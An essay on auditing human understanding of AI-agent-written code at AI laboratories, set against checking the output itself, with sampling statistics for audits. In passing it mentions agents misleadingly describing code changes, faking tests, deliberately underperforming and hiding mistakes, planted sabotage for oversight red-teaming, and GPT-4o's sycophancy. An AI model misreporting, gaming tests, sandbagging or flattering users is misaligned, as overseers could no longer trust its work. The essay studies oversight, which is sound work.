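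An auditor can answer part of the objection by applying the interview rule, which bans only AI that produces the answer or the analysis. The engineer could still run the code and use a debugger, a program that lets her pause the code and step through it.

An engineer needs to manage without AI when the AI is wrong and can't correct itself. Six participants in the interviews described repeatedly giving the model an error message and getting new code that also failed. Today's agents get stuck less often on problems of that size. When they do fail, the problem is likely to be harder, and an engineer who has never followed the code won't know where to start.

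The AI may also be unavailable. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work. A laboratory that stops its own agents after an incident would also have to work without them, and it would need people who could find out what had happened.

Unaided ability matters most when the AI itself is under suspicion. Suppose the laboratory fears that an agent changed the filter to let certain pages through and then described the change misleadingly. The engineer could ask a second instance of the same model to check, but it may share the first one's blind spots or whatever caused the first one's behavior. A different company's model would be more independent, but she would still have to judge its findings. She can't do that if she knows the filter only from what AI has told her.

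The laboratory might want to know how its staff perform both with and without AI, and it can't infer one from the other. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. An auditor could therefore set two similar tasks and let the engineer use her agents for only one. If she does well only with the agents, the laboratory can rely on her for routine repairs, but it needs someone else to investigate the agents.

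## The case for checking the system instead of the people

Some engineers would rather examine what the AI agents produce than examine people through interviews, prediction tests and repair tasks. Customers need correct bills and the public needs safe AI models, and these engineers think an auditor can check for both without asking whether anyone at the company could explain the code.

### Why understanding might be the wrong target

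People already depend on software they couldn't check by reading the code. In *When AI Writes Code You Can't Review*, a developer gives the example of TLS, the encryption that protects web connections. Programmers all use a TLS program every day, though few could verify one line by line.

Understanding a system also doesn't improve it. In Bodkin and colleagues' fictional audit of an evaluation report, the team passes even though the reported score might be wrong. An auditor who ran the evaluation ten more times instead of questioning the team would have learned more about whether the score was reliable.

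Another reason to check the system is the amount of code that agents produce. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, oversees anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of agents at a time, according to *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026). He writes briefs for them and reviews summaries of what they changed. If he divided an eight-hour day equally among 1,000 agents, each would get about 29 seconds. A laboratory that required people to read all the code would lose most of the speed it gains from agents.

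Cherny described where this is heading in "Steps of AI Adoption", posted in July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues quote his remark that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4." At step 3, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Mint's *Claude Code creator says most users are making one mistake* reported that Cherny called verification "probably the single most important thing that people do not get right", but he was talking about giving the AI ways to test its own work.

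Some researchers want to automate the whole research cycle. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu and colleagues present The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. They see it as "a potential paradigm shift in how research is conducted". One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. This was a check on output, because the reviewers judged the paper and didn't need to follow how the system had produced it. The check was also lenient, since the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

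### Checking a system without questioning anyone

Suppose a laboratory wants to check the agent-written filter that chooses web pages for training. It could have people mark 2,000 pages as worth keeping or not, run the filter on them and count its mistakes. If the sample included programming tutorials, this would reveal that the filter throws them away. The laboratory could also release the filter in stages, using it on 1% of new pages at first and stopping if the results looked odd. Or it could have other AI models read the code. Anthropic does this with what Fortune (2026) describes as a team of Claude instances.

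*When AI Writes Code You Can't Review* describes an attempt to rely on such checks. A developer who did not fully understand the mathematics in a research paper on image compression gave the paper to Claude and asked for a working program. Claude wrote about 4,000 lines, some of them in a language the developer had never used. The developer then confirmed that images survived compression and restoration, and that the results matched those of a reference program written in Python. Claude searched its own file-reading code for security weaknesses and found seven, two of them critical. GitHub Copilot found one that Claude had missed, which let a malicious file name run code in the user's browser. The developer calls this approach "arguably more rigorous than traditional code review".

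One fault in the same account is a reason for caution. A mistake in a formula made some values about 1,000 times too large, but the picture didn't turn into garbage, because a later step used smaller numbers, which compensated for the error. The developer argues that errors of this kind are obvious from the picture, yet found this one only by measuring image quality against the reference program. No expert in signal processing has yet reviewed the mathematics.

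Output checks therefore work best when there is something reliable to compare the output with. Fortune reports that a developer used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a new programming language. The rewrite took six days, and Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. A rewritten program can be checked against the old one, but a laboratory trying a new way to train a model has no such reference.

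### What a machine-checked proof settles

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible case. A programmer writes a specification, which states in a precise logical language what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, usually a small program, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. Engineers have used this method on the compiler CompCert and on seL4, the core of an operating system.

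Machine-checked proofs are attractive for AI-written code because nobody has to understand them. If an agent writes a program with a 10,000-line proof and the checker accepts the proof, the program meets its specification even if the agent's description of the program is wrong.

Suppose the invoice program's specification consists of the pricing rules: 10% off business orders of 1,000 euros or more before tax, and 20% tax for everyone. A proof that the program meets this specification would rule out the version that compares the price after tax with the threshold.

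But under these rules, a business order of 990 euros costs 1,188 euros with tax, while an order of 1,000 euros costs 1,080. The program is provably correct, because this is what the specification requires. The proof doesn't show whether the company wants to charge more for the smaller order. If somebody notices the problem, they can add a rule that a larger order must never cost less than a smaller one. No program can satisfy both the old rules and the new one, so the company would have to decide what it wants.

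Proofs also depend on assumptions, such as that the hardware works as described. For much of AI research, nobody knows how to write the specification. A laboratory could prove that its filter discards every page with fewer than 200 words, but not that 200 is the right number, because nobody can define in logic which pages make good training data.

### Who understands the specification and the tests

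Defenders of comprehension audits can reply that somebody still has to understand the specification, and AI may write that too. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with agents, Claude collects users' problems from the original sources and writes them up in a file of intentions that people and machines can both use. An engineer could approve that file with as little scrutiny as she gives code.

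The same is true of tests. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete programs and faked tests among the known failings of AI agents. If an agent wrote both the filter and its tests, a perfect result is weak evidence until someone works out what the tests cover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which even experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

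People who prefer to check output can accept all this and still save a lot of human effort, because a specification is often much shorter than the code and discussing it may require no knowledge of the programming language. A talk on practices at the design software company Figma, summarized by AI Engineer (2026), recommended automating routine checks and having people review functionality and intent. This division of work is sensible, but an auditor would still have to question people about the specification and the tests. A good first question would be why an order of 990 euros costs more than an order of 1,000.

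### Whether AI reviewers share the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer may overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. In that case, adding the second reviewer makes people more confident without catching any more faults.

In an experiment by Poché and colleagues, language models reproduced many of another model's errors, which suggests that the overlap in errors can be large. The task was sorting texts, though, which may be a poor guide to code review. Using AI reviewers from different companies may help, and Copilot did find a weakness that Claude had missed. But this shows only that the two differed on one fault. The developer had no way to count the faults that both missed.

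Human reviewers miss bugs too. As Spinellis argues, AI-generated code tends to look right even when it is faulty, so a person reading it may not easily spot the fault. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind earlier incidents, but whoever approved the changes containing those bugs had presumably missed all of them.

The best protection against shared blind spots is a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares how the results of several automated research systems were checked. In biomedicine, people tested the systems' hypotheses in laboratory experiments, which can show that both an AI and its reviewer are wrong. A computational physics system had to pass checks that its numbers were consistent. Two machine learning systems, The AI Scientist and ScientistTwo, relied partly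 on AI reviewers, although people also judged some of the results. Shared blind spots may therefore matter a good deal in AI research, where comprehension audits are supposed to help.

### Whether approval without understanding is empty

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They are concerned with a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". If the people who approve a new training method don't know what it does, a laboratory can comply with that wording while the AI in effect makes the decision. Bodkin and colleagues would let AI review replace human understanding only if someone proved that the review was adequate. They point out that even Lu and colleagues call safety an open research problem.

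One answer is that people can approve something responsibly by understanding the evidence for it. A hospital director who buys a scanner may know little about the physics, but she can approve it responsibly because she knows how it performed in trials and what would have made her refuse it. An engineer who knows the filter's tests well enough to say which result would have stopped the release is in a similar position, unlike one who has read only an agent's summary and would have approved almost anything. The claim by Bodkin and colleagues is right about the second engineer but too strong as a general rule.

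Nobody has shown that either AI review or human comprehension is adequate, so the demand for proof applies to both.

### Whether people can pay enough attention

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that tests and finished output are enough to evaluate an agent. An agent can take so many sequences of actions that developers can't list them all in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. But current agents ask for permission so often that people develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. People who only supervise also lose practice at the work, and with it the skill they need to notice mistakes.

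The paper also warns that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Cherny accepts that people get tired but draws the opposite conclusion. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second Claude, rather than a person, checks an agent's actions. Replacing people loses little if they click "allow" without reading. Cherny said in a podcast interview that tests had shown auto mode to be safer than approval by tired people, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview.

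Mitchell and colleagues would instead redesign the work so that people stay alert. For example, engineers could write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's, take turns at supervising, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output to see who notices. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and reply that the objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

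Cherny's claim comes from the company that sells the product, and it compares the second Claude with tired people, not with rested people who know the system. It is also about approving single actions, such as deleting a file. A comprehension audit checks whether anyone understands the finished contribution. Engineers who no longer have to approve every action might have more time for that.

### What the two sides really dispute

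Both sides can accept that tests are necessary and that people can't read everything. They disagree about whether human understanding adds anything once a system has passed good output checks. If two systems pass the same tests and AI reviews but people understand only one, the question is whether that one will fail less often or do less harm when it fails.

The best-known evidence is a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues that linked participation in code review to later defects. Bodkin and colleagues connect review with understanding through a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which reviewers said their main challenge was understanding the change. But McIntosh and colleagues measured participation, not how much the reviewers understood. Their study also predates AI agents, so it can't show what human review would add today, when AI reviewers may already have found many of the same defects.

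In a recent experiment by Sankaranarayanan, novices who had to explain the AI's code were more likely to repair a later fault than those who had used AI freely. This suggests that understanding helps people recover from a failure, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have made their programs fail less often.

Evidence for the other side is weaker. Huxiu reports that Cherny said code output per Anthropic engineer had risen by about 250% with no loss of quality or stability. If this is true, and the engineers came to understand less of their code over the same period, then output checks have been making up for the lost understanding. But no outside study has confirmed the claim, and it doesn't include any measurement of what the engineers understood.

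Some failures in AI research may also take a long time to appear. If the document filter removes the wrong pages, the model trained on the rest will be flawed. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the laboratory may never detect such flaws, and that fixing them is costly because the model has to be retrained. Steady quality in this year's products is little evidence that such flaws are absent.

### A study that could settle it

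A laboratory could test the disagreement. It would randomly divide contributions that had passed its usual tests and AI reviews into two groups. In one group, the contributors would spend up to ten hours studying each contribution and then take an unaided test on it. In the other, the laboratory would spend the same amount of staff time on extra tests and AI reviews. People who didn't know which group a contribution belonged to would then record its failures for a year, including how much harm each failure did and how long it took to find and repair.

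If the first group had fewer or less harmful failures, laboratories would have a good reason to require understanding. If the second group did as well or better, laboratories should spend that time checking output instead. The test scores would also show whether the contributors who understood their work best had the fewest failures.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of contributions with extra checks later failed seriously, and understanding cut this to 5%. The laboratory would need about 430 contributions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 in each. The worst failures are probably rarer still, so no laboratory could learn much about them by waiting for them to happen.

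A laboratory could instead plant faults. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a laboratory directs an AI to sabotage research and tests whether its oversight systems detect it. The proposal emphasizes automated oversight, but a laboratory could plant the same sabotage in isolated copies of both groups of contributions. It would count how many cases passed every automatic check and how many of those the contributors caught. Planted sabotage may be easier or harder to spot than real faults, so the laboratory would still need the year of ordinary failures for comparison.

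## How much must be understood, and by whom

A laboratory that wants its staff to understand what AI builds still needs a pass mark for that understanding. If auditors set it too low, anyone who has read the documentation will pass, and if they set it too high, every team will fail, because nobody can explain all of a large system. The law gives little guidance. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, the Act isn't specific about how much those people must understand.

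### A threshold below which oversight is empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human oversight of AI needs a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people can still click "approve" but can no longer control what the AI does.

The threshold is the least understanding that lets someone find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Being very good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. The threshold depends on the field, the person's role and how they use the AI. An engineer who notices that a document filter is discarding the wrong pages, but can't work out why, is below it. To reach it, she doesn't need to be able to write the filter by hand or remember the syntax of its programming language.

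Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. On ordinary days, people can finish their work with AI help, which hides how little they understand. When something unusual happens, they have to work out which assumption failed, and they may be unable to. More accurate AI doesn't solve this, because people get less practice when failures are rare.

The paper sets no threshold score for sufficient understanding and reports no experiment to find one. Lin and colleagues answer the objection that their idea is too abstract by saying that each field has to fill in the details. For software, they suggest asking people, without AI help, to diagnose planted bugs, trace the causes of past incidents and explain the conditions that the code must always satisfy. They consider it a warning sign if a team responds to every bug by handing it back to the AI.

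There is also little evidence of a sudden collapse. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, average success fell gradually from handwritten to AI-written to unseen code, although the programs were tiny and the averages could hide sharp drops for individuals.

When engineers have limited time to find a fault, a gradual decline in their understanding can suddenly leave them unable to prevent the damage. Suppose three engineers need 20, 50 and 70 minutes to find the same fault, and the damage becomes irreversible after an hour. Only the third is too late, although she is just 20 minutes slower than the second. A laboratory could therefore estimate how long it would have to respond to a serious failure, then test whether its staff can diagnose planted faults in that time. This would give it a measurable threshold for each system, though the same threshold may not apply to other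 systems.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also judge understanding by its purpose. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so an overseer knows enough if she can tell that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. To oversee effectively, she also needs the power to act, enough self-control to follow through, and the right intentions. An engineer who fully understands a dangerous training run but has no authority to stop it could pass a comprehension audit and still be unable to prevent the harm.

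### Different depths for different kinds of knowledge

Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of required understanding. Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, code and process, "good familiarity" with the findings and analysis, and a limited understanding of the model's internals. For the internals, they don't have to explain the root causes of the model's behavior or know more about deep learning than the industry generally does. Contributors can pass with minor gaps, which the auditors mention in their report as optional improvements.

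Auditors can apply these levels to any contribution without first working out which decisions depend on it. Bodkin and colleagues also want the same standard to apply whether outsiders or the laboratory's own staff conduct the audit. They admit that their rubrics are immature and need testing in practice.

But the most important knowledge isn't always about design or code. If a laboratory adopts a new training method because one experiment showed a small gain, the quality of that experiment may matter more than any detail of the program. Contributors would still only need to be familiar with the experiment.

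### A register of what people don't grasp

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) start from the decision somebody has to make, such as whether to deploy a system. The decision-maker usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Barrett and colleagues warn that because AI can now write safety cases and other documents, a good one may no longer show that its authors understood the system.

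Under one proposal, the decision-maker writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which she claims that she understands enough to make this particular decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision, and why she is making this decision instead of another. She has to show that she can explain, reason about, challenge and revise each of these, and predict the effect of changes. If she relies on a colleague's understanding, she has to say so and justify her trust.

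The statement includes a register of what she doesn't grasp. For each item, she records how well she grasps it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on grasping it. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless "felicitous ignorance", and she only has to record it. If it does, the gap is a "self-defeater", because it undermines her claim to understand enough. She then has to fill the gap, justify relying on someone else, or refrain from deciding.

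A four-person team tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company was considering an AI agent to write the robots' software. The team's registers included these entries, shortened here:

| What the decision-maker didn't fully grasp | How well they grasped it | Does the decision depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal architecture of the AI model | Only its role | No | Harmless |
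| How well the controls on the agent's code perform | Only their role | Yes | Defeats the decision unless resolved |
| How the team derived the 1-in-10,000 probability in its main safety claim | Not at all | Yes | Defeats the decision unless resolved |
| Whether the company could find and recall faulty code in robots already sold | Partially | Not yet | Harmless for now |

The last gap is harmless for now because RobotCorp is deciding only whether to pay to develop more safety controls, but it will matter when the company decides whether to deploy the agent.

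The register is limited because people may need the knowledge they lack to judge whether a gap matters. For example, the team member who called ignorance of the model's architecture harmless hedged with "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly"). People also can't list gaps they don't know about. To find more of them, Barrett and colleagues suggest going through every part of the safety case with a fixed set of prompts, as in hazard analysis, and investigating any vague sense of unease.

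Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of material they had worked on themselves. But they have designed the tests of understanding without yet taking them, so the trial can't show whether the register's verdicts are right.

### One training recipe, three verdicts

An invented case shows how these approaches can give different results. A laboratory wants its next language model to be better at programming, and three engineers direct agents that revise the training recipe (the data and settings used to train the model). Ana is responsible for the document filter, which selects the web pages to keep. Ben is responsible for the mixer, which sets how often each kind of page appears in training. Carla is responsible for the schedule that controls how quickly the model learns at each stage.

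A small trial model trained with the new recipe scores four points higher on a programming test. The research director has to decide whether to use the recipe for the full-size model. The engineers can explain their own programs in detail and know how they ran the trial, but nobody knows why the model improved. In a drill without AI, the engineers need two days to find a planted fault that would ruin a full-size training run within one day.

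If the auditors find no other gaps, the team passes under the standard of Bodkin and colleagues. At least one engineer can answer each question about the design, code and process, and the standard doesn't require anyone to explain the model's improvement. The team fails under the standard of Lin and colleagues because it is too slow to diagnose a failure, and its good explanations don't make up for that.

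The verdict on the register depends on what the director is deciding. She can approve a medium-sized trial without knowing why the model improved, since the trial will show whether the gain persists. To approve the full-size model, she needs some reason to expect the gain at that size. If she has none, and can't justify relying on someone who does, she shouldn't go ahead.

The verdicts differ partly because the tests apply to different people. Bodkin and colleagues test the people who did the work, Lin and colleagues are concerned with whoever has to step in when something goes wrong, and Barrett and colleagues with whoever makes the decision. A laboratory could use all three tests. The approaches conflict when nobody knows why a change works. Bodkin and colleagues always excuse this, while Barrett and colleagues excuse it only if the decision doesn't depend on why the change works.

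### When each person knows one part

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pass rule under which each important question needs only one contributor who can answer it. They think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for a whole contribution. This is realistic, because large systems have always depended on people who knew different parts. If one person had to know everything, laboratories would have to keep their projects small or accept shallow answers. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest treating understanding as a property of the group, spread across people's roles, documents and routines.

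Perhaps nobody knows how the parts interact. Suppose the full-size model needs 20 billion words of programming text. The old filter kept about that much, so the model would have seen each page once. Ana's new filter discards most programming pages because they contain so many digits and symbols, and keeps only 1 billion words. Ben's mixer still has to supply 20 billion, so it uses every page 20 times. The model memorizes many of these pages and learns much less about programming than the laboratory expected. The trial didn't reveal the problem because the small model needed only half a billion words.

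Ana knows that her filter removes most programming pages, but she thinks plenty are left. Ben knows that his mixer repeats pages when there are too few, but he doesn't know that the supply has shrunk. Carla knows neither fact. All three describe their own programs correctly, but the failure comes from how Ana's and Ben's programs interact.

The director can't fill this gap by trusting her engineers, because each of them trusts the others. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which a chief executive defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. They leave open what would justify such trust.

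Bodkin and colleagues require contributors to understand how components interact, so their rule doesn't excuse the gap. But to find it, an auditor has to ask the right question, such as how many times the model will see each programming page. Ana and Ben might then work out the answer during the meeting. That would show only that the team could have known about the problem when they approved the recipe. The audit is supposed to judge what people understood at that time, so it should still count this as a gap.

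An auditor could find such questions by following one page through the entire recipe, as financial auditors follow a transaction. Before the meeting, Ana and Ben could each write down how many times they expect the model to see the page. Both would write "once", which the mixer's records would show is wrong.

Auditors can't check every interaction in a large system. Three components have 3 possible pairs, but 10 have 45 and 30 have 435. Auditors would have to focus on pairs where one component supplies the other, especially if an agent has recently changed either one. A reasonable pass mark would let people specialize but require at least one person to understand each important connection.

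Something similar appears to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined several changes, including new uses of people's feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have contributed to the flattery. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company withdrew the update.

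A comprehension audit might not have prevented this. An engineer could have known that a new reward would weaken the old one without foreseeing that the model would start flattering people. But a good first question would have been what the old reward had been preventing.

### When someone leaves

A team that passes because one person knows the answer can lose that knowledge when the person resigns. Suppose Ben leaves. Under the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, the auditors check the records to confirm that he was responsible for the mixer. Anyone who keeps building on it then has to learn how it works by a deadline that depends on the risk, about two months for important systems. Until then, the team can get a conditional pass even if nobody can explain a core part of the design. If Ben were still there and couldn't explain it, the team would fail.

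This leniency is practical, since people must be free to change jobs and their colleagues need time to learn. But a faulty mixer does the same damage whether the person who understood it has left or nobody ever understood it. Two months is also a long time when agents write most of the code. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code, so an engineer there now adds about as much in two months as in sixteen months at the 2024 rate.

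Bodkin and colleagues offer the two months as a judgment and cite no evidence for it. A laboratory could test this estimate by giving engineers new to a component a fault-finding task every two weeks and recording how long they take to do as well as the component's builders. In the meantime, the laboratory could make only urgent repairs to Ben's mixer and delay any full-size training run that depends on it.

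If Naur was right that documents don't fully capture what programmers know, Ben's successor may learn from them what the mixer does but not why Ben rejected the alternatives. Auditors could reduce this risk by reporting how many people can answer each important question. If only Ben can explain the mixer, the laboratory should have him teach someone else before he leaves.

### The exemption for model internals

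Every team would fail without the exemption for model internals, because nobody can yet trace most of a model's behavior to its causes. Examiners of nuclear reactor operators have an easier task, because engineers understand the principles of a reactor well.

But the exemption lets a team pass when no one knows why its model behaves as it does. Suppose the new recipe produces a model that writes better programs but sometimes hides its mistakes. The engineers have recorded this behavior and can describe the tests that revealed it. They can't say why it happens, or whether it also happens in situations they haven't tested. They could still pass, and a board member who saw only the grade might think the engineers understood the model.

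The standard could also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Bodkin and colleagues do not require contributors to know more about deep learning than "prevails in the industry". If researchers throughout the industry leave more work to agents, that level may drop, and the standard would drop with it. Auditors could prevent this by keeping a written list of what contributors must be able to explain and removing items only for a stated reason.

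They would also have to decide where the exemption begins. In the GPT-4o case, the weight of each reward signal was part of the training recipe, so contributors should have known it. Explaining why the resulting model flattered people partly requires understanding its internals. A team shouldn't be able to use the exemption to avoid questions about the recipe.

The register suggests that ignorance of a model's internals is acceptable where safeguards don't depend on them. RobotCorp's safety case relied partly on physical safeguards on the robots, which work regardless of why the coding agent writes bad code. One team member worried that the model might deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, which would make every claim about those abilities unreliable. The team replied that the safeguards didn't depend on those claims.

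A company may release a chatbot because it behaved well in tests, with no other safeguard. The decision then depends on the chatbot also behaving well in untested situations. The tests are weaker evidence that it will if nobody knows why it behaved well in them.

Auditors could therefore keep the exemption but require contributors to list the important behavior they can't explain and say what would prevent harm if that behavior changed. If the answer is a safeguard that works regardless of the model's reasons, the gap in understanding is probably harmless. If the only answer is that the model did well in tests, auditors should note this next to the grade in their report. Barrett and colleagues note that it may be useful to know that people can't understand a highly advanced AI. A director who knew this before a release could limit the release or delay it.

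## What a sample of deep reviews can show

Whatever pass mark a laboratory chooses, auditors can apply it to only a small part of the work. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, 22 audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours, or roughly 45 hours each. If a laboratory completed 400 contributions in a quarter, auditing them all would take 18,000 hours, or about 35 auditors working full time. Auditors would therefore do sampled deep reviews, examining a few contributions thoroughly and using the results to judge the rest.

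### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Suppose that 10% of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit because nobody understands them well enough. A contribution picked at random has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that two in a row pass is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that 22 in a row pass is 0.9²², or about 10%, so 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

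More generally, if a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Auditors who want to find at least one failure with probability *d* need that chance to be no more than 1 − *d*. Taking logarithms gives the number of audits, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With *f* at 10% and *d* at 90%, this gives −2.3026 / −0.1054 = 21.9, which rounds up to 22 audits. With *f* at 25% and *d* at 99%, it gives −4.6052 / −0.2877 = 16.01, which rounds up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues publish the values for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, and the row for 1% is calculated with the same formula.

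| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula slightly overstates how many audits a small laboratory needs. If five of 50 contributions would fail, 18 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, because each pass raises the share of failures among the contributions not yet audited.

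Samples of this size suit the problem that most worries Bodkin and colleagues, a loss of understanding across a whole organization. A budget of 17 audits a quarter, which they consider modest, would almost certainly expose the problem if 25% of the work were poorly understood. But a random sample is unlikely to catch a single dangerous gap. If only one of 400 contributions would fail, 22 random audits have a 5.5% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore choose the most critical contributions deliberately.

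Nobody knows the failure rate at any AI laboratory. Surveys in which reviewers admit to gaps in their understanding can't measure it, because a team can pass an audit despite minor gaps, and one member can answer questions that another can't.

### When the auditors make mistakes

The table is correct only if auditors fail every team that doesn't understand its work. In practice, they will pass some of these teams. Suppose they catch 60% of the teams that should fail. If 10% of contributions are poorly understood, each random audit has a 6% chance of finding a failure (10% × 60%). Putting 6% into the formula gives −2.3026 / −0.0619 = 37.2, so the auditors need 38 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they still do only 22, their chance falls to 74%.

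They will also give some false fails. Suppose they wrongly fail 5% of the teams that do understand their work. Among 22 random audits, one would expect 2.2 poorly understood contributions and 19.8 sound ones. The auditors would then report, on average:

- 2.2 × 60% = 1.3 true failures
- 19.8 × 5% = 1.0 false failures

More than four in ten of the failures would be mistakes. Under the proposed rules, each would pause a release until the team passed a follow-up or won an appeal.

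False fails also make a single failure poor evidence that the laboratory as a whole is losing its understanding. If every team understood its work perfectly, there would still be a 68% chance of at least one failure in 22 audits (1 − 0.95²²). If 10% of contributions were poorly understood, the chance would be 91%. Bodkin and colleagues say that one failure should trigger closer scrutiny, which is reasonable if auditors first check whether the failure was genuine.

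The 60% and 5% are invented, since nobody has measured either rate.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose all 22 audits result in a pass, and the auditors never make mistakes. The failure rate could still be well above zero, because the auditors may have been lucky. To find how high it could be, one looks for the rate at which 22 passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − *f*)²² = 0.05
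- 1 − *f* = 0.05^(1/22) = 0.873
- *f* = 12.7%

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 12.7% of contributions would fail. In a laboratory with 400 contributions, there could still be about 50 that nobody understands well enough. To lower the limit to 5%, the auditors would need 59 passes in a row, and to lower it to 1%, 299. If auditors catch only 60% of real failures and never fail a sound team, the limit after 22 passes rises to about 21% (12.7% / 0.6).

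A sample with some failures is just as imprecise. Two failures in 22 audits suggest a rate of 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. A rise to four failures in the next quarter could easily be chance. To follow a trend, a laboratory has to combine the results of several quarters or count something more common than failures.

### Several audits of one team

All these calculations assume that audits are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Bodkin and colleagues state this assumption, but it will often be false for audits of the same team, because the members, manager, deadlines and habits stay the same from one contribution to the next. A team that approved one change after reading only an agent's summary probably approved others that way.

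Suppose a laboratory has 20 teams of equal size. Two understand none of their contributions and the other 18 understand all of theirs, so 10% of contributions would fail an audit. Auditors have to learn each team's systems, so to save time they do all 22 audits in four randomly chosen teams. The chance that both weak teams are outside those four is 16/20 × 15/19, or 63%. The auditors therefore have only a 37% chance of finding a failure, the same as if they had done one audit in each of the four teams.

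If they instead did two audits in each of 11 teams, the chance would be 81%. If they did at least one audit in every team, they would be certain to find both weak teams.

Real teams are rarely so extreme. Statisticians allow for partial similarity by dividing the number of audits by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of audits per team and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a team are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different teams) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* were 0.3, 22 audits in four teams would be about as informative as nine independent ones, and 22 in 11 teams about as informative as 17. Bodkin and colleagues suggest sampling across organizational units, which reduces the problem. Auditors should also publish how many teams they visited, since the number of audits alone can mislead.

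### Random and risk-based selection

Auditors can choose contributions at random, or they can look for those most likely to fail. They might use process metrics to find a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less often. They might also choose a contribution because it is new, is important, or affects an upcoming release.

Suppose the metrics flag 80 of the laboratory's 400 contributions, and 30% of those would fail an audit, compared with 5% of the other 320. That makes 24 failures in the flagged group and 16 in the rest, or 10% overall. If the audits are accurate, auditing seven flagged contributions gives a better than 90% chance of finding at least one failure, while random selection needs 22 audits to do the same. If the metrics predict failure reasonably well, risk-based selection finds problems with far fewer audits.

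But targeting flagged contributions overstates the failure rate of the laboratory as a whole. If the auditors choose 11 contributions from the flagged group and 11 at random, they can expect 3.3 failures from the flagged group and 1.1 from the random sample. That is 4.4 failures in 22 audits, or 20%, which is twice the true rate. A laboratory whose metrics became better at flagging failures would appear to be getting worse, even if its true failure rate had not changed.

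Bodkin and colleagues therefore want some of the audits to be random and want auditors to report those separately from the rest. But having fewer random audits makes the estimate of the failure rate less certain. If only 11 of the 22 audits are random and all 11 pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 24%.

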